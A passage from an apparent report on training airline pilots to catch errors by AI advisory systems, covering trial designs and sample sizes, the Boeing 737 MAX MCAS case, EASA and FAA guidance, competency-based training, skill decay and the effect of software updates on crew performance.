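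All the crews would read the same description of the system's limits. One group would get no further training, a second would also experience the system's errors in a simulator, a third would practise communicating with it, and a fourth would do both. Comparing the groups can show what each kind of practice adds to the description, and whether the two work better together.

It would need many more crews than Johnson's experiment. Suppose 50% of crews handle a new AI failure well without a particular kind of practice, and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 75%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual significance level, the number of crews they need with that practice, and again without it, is:

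(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 55

A total of 110 two-pilot crews would be enough, because every crew counts in both the experience and communication comparisons. Testing whether the two kinds of practice work better together would take more crews. With ten crews on each side, the chance of detecting the same improvement would be only about 22%. Testing each crew on several failures would reduce the number of crews needed, but not in proportion, since a crew that handles one failure well is more likely to handle the next.

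The test should include one failure crews practised and one they did not, because the Berlin results suggest that experience may help only with the practised one. It also needs matched runs in which the AI is right. The instructors who score the runs should not know which training each crew received.

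## What training rules and programmes require

Airlines have to train pilots on the equipment they fly, and that duty would cover an AI adviser just as it covers a new autopilot. In Europe, EASA approves a minimum training syllabus when it certifies a new aircraft type, and airlines must base their courses on it. In the US, the FAA's Flight Standardization Board decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to another. Either regulator could require a simulator exercise on an AI failure without a new AI law.

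A regulator will require an exercise on a particular failure only if it knows that the failure matters, and it gets much of that knowledge from the manufacturer. This arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. False readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

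Pilots moving from the previous 737 had taken a short computer course with no simulator session, and their manuals did not explain MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to let it leave MCAS out. The FAA officials responsible for training agreed, without knowing that Boeing had extended the software to work at low speeds. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The maker of an AI adviser could have a similar financial reason to keep training short.

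After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure: switch off the electric trim and turn a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew switched it off but were flying too fast to turn the wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A written instruction had not prepared them for how the procedure would feel at that speed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted trim movement but not the shaking control column and disagreeing instruments that a failed sensor also causes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the trim within seconds. Designers of an AI scenario could make the same mistake if they reproduced the wrong recommendation without the other demands on the crew.

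The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after the second crash. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors and acted only once each time the angle became too steep. Pilots also had to complete ground training and these exercises in a full flight simulator:

| Exercise | What it lets pilots experience |
|---|---|
| MCAS activates near a stall, in manual flight | What the software does when it works correctly |
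| The stabiliser runs away | Stopping the electric trim and using the wheel |
| Manual trim on an approach, a missed approach and a level-off | How much effort the wheel takes in ordinary manoeuvres |
| The monitor that compares the two flight control computers trips | The warnings and the loss of automatic functions |
| A sensor reads falsely high on take-off | Several misleading alarms at once, followed by a missed approach |

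The list includes MCAS working properly. This serves some of the same purpose as the matched runs for the diversion adviser, because pilots who have seen only the failure have no way to know what normal operation looks like.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good precedent for requiring an exercise on one known, severe failure. It is a weaker precedent for learned systems, whose failures are harder to trace and list. The regulators also didn't rely on training alone for the MAX.

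### EASA's provisions on AI

In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, EASA wants pilots' training to include "procedures for handling possible outputs of the ODD monitoring and output confidence monitoring". ODD stands for operational design domain. For Daedalean's landing system, this would mean teaching pilots what to do when the system marks its guidance as invalid or highly uncertain.

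That request covers training only for failures that a monitor detects. When the diversion adviser shows 92% confidence in an airport with a flooded runway, it gives the crew no warning.

In the same guidance, EASA warns more broadly that failures may occur in unexpected ways and that "end users may not be trained to recognise and respond to cascading AI failures". However, most of the objectives that follow are for designers. The system should diagnose its own failure, tell the crew how it affects the results, and propose an alternative, such as a manual process or another source of information. An advisory system can't do any of this if it cannot detect that its runway report is out of date.

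Under two further provisions for organisations, an airline should define the competencies its staff need to deal with AI systems and adapt its training syllabus, and pilots' licences and certificates should take account of AI. EASA also recommends that everyone from top managers to instructors, examiners and inspectors receive awareness training in subjects such as basic AI concepts and human factors. These provisions don't specify a simulator exercise, a number of hours or a standard for passing.

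EASA gives training another purpose, which it calls "latent explainability". Pilots who have already learned how a system works can interpret its output when there is no time to read an explanation. This is a sensible reason to require developers to supply training material, including the diagram of which outputs share which inputs. However, a developer could use that material to excuse a display that explains too little.

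None of this binds an airline yet. EASA's AI roadmap of May 2023 carries a disclaimer that it is for information only. The guidance is a set of anticipated requirements, which EASA plans to turn into general rules through a rulemaking task. The terms of reference for that task name aircrew and training organisations among those affected and list the regulation that governs pilot licensing and training. The rules for pilots could therefore change, but that list is not a commitment to failure training.

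The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA says respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. As passed in 2024, that section requires designers to make human oversight possible, which includes helping people understand a system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. The requirement to assign oversight to people with the necessary training is in Section 3. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to each area of aviation. Training duties for airlines would more naturally come in that proposal.

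The consultation on the draft third issue of the guidance closed on 12 August 2026. In its September conference paper, EASA still described both documents as proposals. It included training in its description of a "clear and workable human role" and suggested that authorities ask applicants how they had addressed it. Authorities could ask specifically which failures pilots had practised and which they had only read about.

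Some people in the training industry think EASA has paid too little attention to crews. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a head of training complains that the agency's roadmap mentions flight crew training only briefly, as a use for AI tools. This criticism is fair to the roadmap but less fair to the 2024 guidance.

### The FAA and ICAO

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out how the agency will approve AI systems and use AI in its own safety work. It places no training duty on airlines. One of its principles is to avoid personification, which means treating AI as a tool rather than as something like a human. This fits poorly with European talk of AI teammates. The FAA's wording has an advantage for training, because pilots who think of an AI adviser as a colleague may expect it to tell them that its data link has failed.

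The FAA's 2022 circular on flight path management gives more practical advice. It recommends training pilots to monitor, manage automated systems and fly by hand, so that they can intervene when the automation doesn't do what they intended. The circular is advisory, and the FAA wrote it with conventional automation in mind. An airline could use its approach for an AI landing aid that steers badly. It would help less with an AI's diversion recommendation, because a crew can fly well and still follow the recommendation to an unsuitable airport.

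US rules sometimes require training for a specific failure. Since March 2019, airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. A future rule on AI could also specify a failure, once regulators agree on which one.

ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training*, first published in 2013, is guidance that national authorities can adopt. It lists training topics for each generation of aircraft, including automation management, and how often crews should cover them. The original manual predates any practical plan for machine-learning systems on the flight deck, so its examples are about autopilots and flight management computers.

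### Fitting AI failures into evidence-based training

An airline that uses EBT could add the diversion session without restructuring its programme. The session would join a module's other scenarios, under automation management or adverse weather. The existing competencies cover much of what the crew have to do.

Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*, propose behaviours for four of these competencies. Their wording is too general for an instructor to score, but it can be made specific to the old runway report:

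| Competency | Behaviour proposed by Sarikaya and colleagues | What an instructor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Recognising AI uncertainty and system drift | Reads out the age of A's runway report before accepting the ranking |
| Decision-making | Critically evaluating recommendations | Gets A's current runway condition, then accepts or rejects the ranking accordingly |
| Communication | Clearly stating disagreement with the AI | Tells the other pilot which figure is doubtful and why |
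| Workload management | Balancing monitoring and manual intervention | Keeps one pilot flying and watching the fuel while the other checks |

Two of the original behaviours have deeper problems. A crew can't usually see system drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, during one flight, so detecting it is a job for the people who monitor the adviser across the whole fleet. An instructor who looks only for disagreement with the AI will give no credit to a crew that checks a correct recommendation and follows it. The lists also need a behaviour for using the adviser again after a fault has cleared, such as "confirms that the data are recent before relying on the next ranking".

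A bigger gap is in how EBT chooses malfunctions. Crews can't practise every fault, so EBT groups faults by the demands they place on the crew: urgent action, a complex procedure, degraded control of the aircraft, lost instruments, or consequences that need managing for the rest of the flight. Practising one fault from a group counts as preparation for the others. A confident but wrong recommendation from an AI system makes none of these demands when it appears. Unless EBT adds a group for faults that give no alert, airlines could cover every existing group without including such a recommendation in training.

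EASA's 2024 guidance could help with EBT's shortage of operational data on AI. EASA wants organisations to continuously assess AI systems using in-service events, and to give users a way to report weaknesses. In their paper on safety management systems, Ziakkas and colleagues suggest tracking how often crews override an AI system and how often crew and AI decisions conflict.

Airlines would need to interpret override rates carefully. In the earlier worked example, training nearly doubled a pilot's overrides, and an airline looking only at that number might conclude that the AI had become much worse. To find the cause, it would have to investigate a sample of cases, including some in which the crew accepted the advice.

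### Does AI need a competency of its own?

The main argument for a separate competency is that existing training can't be adapted enough. Ziakkas and colleagues write that human–AI teaming "cannot be addressed through incremental updates" and requires a transformation of course design and assessment. Pilots would need to interpret probabilities and adjust their trust, which older automation rarely required. A separate grade would also make problems easier to identify. If an airline records a poor AI session only as "decision-making: 2", nobody reviewing the figures later will know that AI was involved.

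EASA's idea of "human-AI resource management" offers some support. EASA models it on crew resource management, the communication and teamwork training that airlines introduced after accidents in which crews had failed to share what they knew. It expects AI to bring specific problems with communication, situation awareness, problem-solving, decision-making and teamwork. But the related objective is for designers to minimise errors in these areas, and it does not create a competency for pilots.

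The history of crew resource management can also support the opposite view. Airlines first taught it as a separate course, and later built its content into competencies that instructors assess on every flight. Sarikaya and colleagues take that approach to AI, arguing that the behaviours fit existing competencies if instructors reinterpret them. Ziakkas and colleagues write of transformation, but they also want the new training to align with EBT, and they conclude that human–AI teaming is an evolutionary challenge rather than a departure from established safety principles.

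A separate competency for AI teaming could also count the same mistake twice. A crew that never questions the AI's runway report, for example, could lose marks for poor situation awareness and again for poor AI teaming.

The disagreement depends on whether crews who handle conventional failures well also handle AI failures well, which researchers could test. If the same crews do well at both, a new competency adds little; otherwise, there might be a distinct skill to measure. In the Berlin experiments, practice with missed alarms didn't help people catch a wrong diagnosis, so a single grade for AI teaming might average several skills that have little to do with each other.

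For now, it is better to keep the existing competencies than to create a new one, add a few specific behaviours, and label each scenario with the AI failure mode it contains. The airline could then review the grades from every session with a confident but wrong AI output. Sarikaya and colleagues note that regulators have no agreed definitions of these behaviours, so airlines in different countries would at first be measuring different things.

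### What airlines, unions and air forces are doing

Sarikaya and two colleagues wrote a case study of Turkish Airlines, and two of the three work at its flight training centre. The airline uses AI to plan flights, schedule crews, predict maintenance needs and analyse safety data. These systems affect pilots, but none is a cockpit teammate.

Sarikaya and colleagues describe scenario-based training at Turkish Airlines as a "critical pedagogical mechanism" and recommend scenarios with ambiguous, conflicting or degraded AI output. They don't describe a course, give the number of people trained or report any results. They also describe their evidence inconsistently. The text lists interviews, internal policies and training materials, while the methods table lists literature, regulatory documents and operational reports. The study offers useful ideas, but it doesn't establish that the airline has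 trained pilots to handle AI failures.

Its most practical findings concern who feels able to challenge an AI system. According to the interviews, staff from different cultural backgrounds could interpret the same output differently. People used to deferring to authority may treat the system's output as the company's position. People could also be reluctant to challenge AI advice if they are unsure who is accountable for decisions based on it. A first officer who thinks the airline chose the adviser's ranking may hesitate to question it, so the briefing for the diversion session should tell crews they are free to reject it.

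Other airlines appear to be at a similar stage. Ziakkas and colleagues report that Turkish Airlines, the Lufthansa Group and Sky Express have "planned and begun" to integrate AI analytics into their safety management. That statement is about office systems and does not cover crew training.

Pilot unions accept AI as an aid but want limits on it. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), from the European and international pilots' associations, calls for calibrated trust, explainable systems and training that preserves core pilot competencies, with people keeping full control. Those competencies matter for failure training, because a crew can't calculate a landing distance to check the AI adviser if they have forgotten how. The associations' *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* also puts the data rights of aviation professionals first among the urgent issues.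 Airlines will need pilots' cooperation on data rights if they want to use recordings of overrides and accepted errors in EBT.

The EU-funded HAIKU project, which began in 2022, developed prototype AI assistants to help pilots recover from startle and replan a route. Pilots spent a few hours with the prototypes to help researchers evaluate the designs, not as part of a training programme.

Air forces have moved faster with the aircraft themselves. In 2023, the US research agency DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock combat against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over but didn't need to. The Air Force has since set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how pilots will fight alongside uncrewed aircraft. This work with test crews and tactics could well lead to a training course, but it is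 not evidence that ordinary squadrons have practised with an uncrewed teammate that fails.

Of these efforts, only the 737 MAX exercises are certain to have reached large numbers of airline pilots, and those exercises were about conventional software.

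## Whether simulator gains reach real flights

The main experiments with pilots tested them in the simulator where they had trained, within hours of the training. An airline needs a crew to do well months later, on an ordinary flight, with whatever version of the AI system the airline is using by then. That will happen only if pilots remember what they learned, notice a failure when they aren't expecting one, and look for cues that still apply. It must also be possible for a person to catch the failure in time.

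Simulator practice can carry over to a real aircraft, at least for flying skills. The FAA report *Preliminary Results of an Experiment to Evaluate Transfer* describes research in which student pilots tried to recover a real aerobatic aeroplane from four upsets, where an aircraft has pitched or rolled to a dangerous angle. Those who had trained in a simulator did better than an untrained group. But a student who takes off for a test of upset recovery knows roughly what is coming and can see the horizon tilt, while a crew given a wrong diversion recommendation from an AI has no such warning or visible sign of the problem.

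It is harder to show that upset training has made airline flights safer. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, the head of training at the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, says the training and awareness campaigns have helped improve safety. That is his opinion, and he may be right, but accident rates alone can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of other changes.

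### How long the training lasts

Few of the 22 pilot-training studies that Szawranskyj and Choudhury reviewed looked at long-term outcomes. The best evidence on forgetting comes from older tasks and from medicine.

Sitterley and Berge (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, trained 45 novices to fly a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit, and tested groups of five after gaps of one to six months. Manual control was still acceptable after two months, then became 1.7 to 3.1 times worse, depending on the measure. Performance on emergency procedures declined much faster. It was unacceptable after one month and had worsened more than tenfold after four.

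*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* cites a 1971 study in which experienced pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months of inactivity. These skills include recalling the steps of a procedure, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. A crew needs much the same skills to check an AI system's advice.

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of the autopilot and flight management system seemed to fade more easily than knowledge of basic flight controls and engines. Collecting and combining information also seemed more vulnerable than planning or communicating. Crews need those more vulnerable skills to catch AI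 failures. For example, they catch an old runway report by collecting information and comparing it with the AI's recommendation.

This study compared different pilots, with only eight in each group, so it can't show how much skill any one of them had lost. Half of the 24 had trouble programming and verifying a holding pattern, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. Airline pilots might forget less than these groups because they fly every week and visit the simulator every six months, but a pilot whose AI adviser is nearly always right gets almost no practice with its failures, however often they fly, so the whole period between simulator sessions counts as time away from that skill.

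The evidence on upset recovery is thin. Knotts (2012), in *Calspan Loss-of-Control Studies Using In-flight Simulation*, lists a study that retested 40 airline pilots to find out how often they need refresher training. He recommends a refresher every three to five years, but his presentation includes no measurements of skill decay to support that interval. Knotts was president of Calspan, which provides upset training.

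More initial practice may not solve the problem. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The extra practice improved their performance, but the two groups did not differ after two years. In a related experiment, students with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their earlier standard. Training can therefore help people recover a skill even when their first attempt goes badly, although a crew may get only one attempt at an AI failure.

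People forget different medical skills at different rates. Beginners in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (2026) kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity* (2025), emergency doctors' skill at an ultrasound examination of the heart fell by more than 30% in six months without practice. No comparable figure exists for diagnosing an AI system's errors, so an airline would have to measure how quickly that skill fades.

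Sitterley and Berge also tested refreshers. Briefings and checklists generally restored performance on emergency procedures, while manual control needed some simulator practice. An airline could similarly give pilots a ten-minute exercise on the diversion adviser between simulator sessions. This might help them remember what to check, but it is less likely to help them recognise when to check, because they would already know what the exercise was about.

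### Failures that almost never happen

In a simulator, pilots expect something to go wrong. On the line, they may wait years. Suppose a pilot uses the diversion adviser 20 times a year and it is wrong in 1% of uses. The chance of at least one error in the six months after training is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

About half of all pilots would not have seen the adviser make an error after 69 uses, or nearly three and a half years. If the adviser were wrong in only 0.1% of uses, about half would not have seen an error after about 35 years, which is longer than many careers.

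People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

After further experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) attributed this effect to a change in people's willingness to report a target, rather than in their ability to tell targets from other objects. A long run of good advice might likewise make pilots less willing to doubt the adviser without making them worse at judging it. Practice with many failures would make them more willing to doubt it, but could also lead them to override correct advice more often, which can do more harm than catching the extra failures does good.

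The same experiments offer some support for simulator training. Brief retraining periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep to a good standard during later periods with few targets and no feedback. A recurrent simulator session provides similar brief practice. However, the volunteers only had to search, while a crew also has to fly the aircraft and may not think of itself as searching for anything. The volunteers' quiet periods were also far shorter than six months.

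The first failure is especially easy to miss. In the Berlin experiment on missed alarms, most people who had only been warned about such failures overlooked the first one, while most of those who had experienced them in training caught it. This is the best evidence that a simulated failure can take the place of the first real one, but the participants had experienced the simulated failures recently.

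Weapons are rare in baggage, so airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. An airline couldn't safely give false diversion advice to a crew with passengers on board, but it could do so in exercises on the ground, where a pilot might see 50 recommendations, one of them wrong. This would be closer to normal use than a simulator session in which every second recommendation is wrong, and would cost much less.

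### After a software update

Training can also go out of date while pilots still remember it. Suppose a crew have learned to check the age of the adviser's runway reports. The developer then fixes the data link and retrains the model, but the new version sometimes misreads notices about closed runways. The crew see that the report is four minutes old and accept the recommendation, although checking the report's age doesn't reveal whether the adviser has misread a notice.

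In this invented comparison, crews catch 95% of errors caused by old reports, which they have practised, and 40% of errors caused by misread notices, which they haven't.

| Per 1,000 uses | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from old runway reports | 10 | 2 |
| Errors from misread notices | 0 | 3 |
| Total errors | 10 | 5 |
| Errors that crews miss | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The new version makes half as many errors, but crews miss nearly four times as many.

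Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a study of people who had to decide when to accept an AI system's recommendations. An update could make the AI more accurate but make the team perform worse, because the new version made errors where people had learned to trust the old one. They proposed penalising such new errors when retraining a model, which usually means giving up some accuracy.

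Their experiment used a simple, repeated task rather than a flight deck. Pilots would also know about the update and could train for it, but only for the changes that somebody had found. Training TaxiNet further for one part of the runway made it worse overall, and a release note written before anyone tested the new version would have described only the intended improvement.

Training that leaves people worse off than no training is called negative training. Its effect is negative transfer, which *Negative transfer of training* defines as people with a particular training performing worse in a new task or setting than people without it. The crew in the runway example would fit this definition if they did not call the controller because of the recent report, and an untrained crew would have called. If both crews would have accepted the advice, the training made no difference in that case.

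Instructors can be wrong about which exercises will do harm. Some aviation experts worried that pilots who deliberately fly past stall alarms in a simulator would respond more slowly to real ones. Researchers expected the same in the stall recovery experiment but did not find it. But they had no untrained group, so they couldn't show whether either kind of training was worse than none.

An airline can reduce the risk by teaching checks that don't depend on the adviser. Asking the controller for the runway's condition before committing to an airport works with any version of the adviser, whereas checking the age of the runway report addresses how one version fails. The broader check takes longer and uses the radio, so crews can't make it for every small decision, but it is the better habit to practise for choices that are hard to reverse.

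### When the design should change instead

Many engineers and human factors researchers hold that training should not make up for poor design. A design change works on every flight, while training works only for crews who remember it and notice that they need it. In the worked diversion session, for example, the crew would never have seen the wrong recommendation if the adviser did not rank airports whose runway reports were more than 30 minutes old. This change would also withhold some good advice, but it would not depend on crews remembering their training.

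Other failures leave crews too little time to notice them. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute covers the last 200 feet in 17 seconds. In the Delft trial of varied practice, pilots took about two minutes on average to identify the drifting airspeed reading, even though they knew to expect malfunctions. If a camera-based landing aid drifted as subtly below 200 feet, no realistic amount of training would let crews catch it reliably. The designers would have to provide a second source of guidance and an automatic comparison between the two, or stop pilots from relying on the aid below that height.

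The Delft researchers who ran the autopilot trial accept much of this argument. They agree that training should not compensate for bad design and that some failures are too complex or too hard to detect. They defend better training because it takes relatively little time and money.

Designers can't remove every failure either, since monitors miss some errors and retrained networks can develop new weaknesses. Knotts mentions a more radical solution for upsets, in which automatic control handles them instead of the pilot. This would replace failures that pilots handle badly with failures of the new automation, and somebody would still have to decide what pilots should do about those.

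Some training can change sooner than a learned system. An airline can send pilots a bulletin within days, while a new version of the system needs retraining, testing and approval. But a bulletin after the first 737 MAX crash did not prepare the second crew for what they faced. Simulator training takes longer to update. If pilots visit the simulator every six months, a new exercise takes six months to reach everyone, and the average pilot waits three. An airline that discovers a serious fault can switch off the affected function the same day, which is usually the right response.

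Training is therefore best suited to failures that remain after designers have done what they reasonably can. For training to help, the crew also need a cue, an independent source of information and enough time to use it. The storm forecast that lags behind the weather radar meets all these conditions, but the drifting landing aid doesn't give the crew enough time.

### A trial of lasting benefit

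A trial to test whether the effects of failure practice last would compare two groups of qualified airline crews. Both would read the same description of a real AI adviser and spend the same time with it in the simulator. One group would practise with varied failures, hints and matched runs in which the advice is right. The other would fly conventional problems with the adviser working normally. Because both groups would be equally familiar with the display, any difference between them would come from the failure practice.

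| Part of the trial | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A real learned model, frozen, with recorded errors | Every crew meets the same authentic failures |
| Assignment | Random, with two pilots in each crew | Pilots on the line work in pairs |
| First test | Straight after training | Shows what the crews learned |
| Second test | Six months later, at a normal simulator visit | Shows what they kept |
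| Test failures | Types absent from training, different in each test | Shows whether the skill extends beyond practised cues |
| Correct advice | Three runs for each run with a failure, including one in which the advice looks doubtful | Makes failures less expected and reveals wrong overrides |
| Scoring | From recordings, by people who don't know each crew's training | Prevents expectations from influencing the scores |

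The main result would be the share of crews that handle the failure successfully at six months. The researchers would define success in advance as questioning the wrong advice before the fuel deadline and landing at a suitable airport with the required reserve. Only the first failure in that session should count, because a crew that has just met one will be looking for another. The first test gives both groups extra practice, so the comparison between them stays fair, but both may do better at six months than crews in normal service would.

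Suppose 50% of crews succeed without failure practice and 75% succeed with it. The number of crews needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided 5% test, is:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.625 × 0.375) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 57.6

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.625 is the average of the two success rates. Rounding up gives 58 crews per group, or 232 pilots in all. The figure of 55 used earlier for a similar comparison comes from a simpler formula. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 65%, would take about 170 crews per group.

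Some pilots won't return for the second test. In the study by Lubold and colleagues, 11 of the 16 pilots who had been away from flying returned after five months. At that rate, the researchers would need to start with 85 crews per group and form new pairs from the pilots who return. Holding the second test during compulsory simulator visits should keep more pilots in the study.

Fifty-eight crews per group would be too few to show whether training makes crews reject correct advice more often. If about 10% of crews in each group did so in one doubtful-looking run, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points. Training could therefore raise the rate by several points without a detectable difference, and even a five-point rise can outweigh the benefit of training when the AI is rarely wrong. More runs with doubtful but correct advice would narrow the margin but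 lengthen the sessions.

All of this would still take place in a simulator. To test for the same improvement on real flights, researchers would need about 58 real errors by the adviser in each group. If captains use the adviser 20 times a year and it is wrong in 1% of uses, researchers would have to follow 290 captains per group for a year, or 2,900 if it is wrong in 0.1%. They would also have to compare recorded advice with the weather and runway reports of the day to find the errors that crews accepted without noticing. A large airline could make this possible by training its captains in a random order, so that those still waiting for the course form the comparison group.
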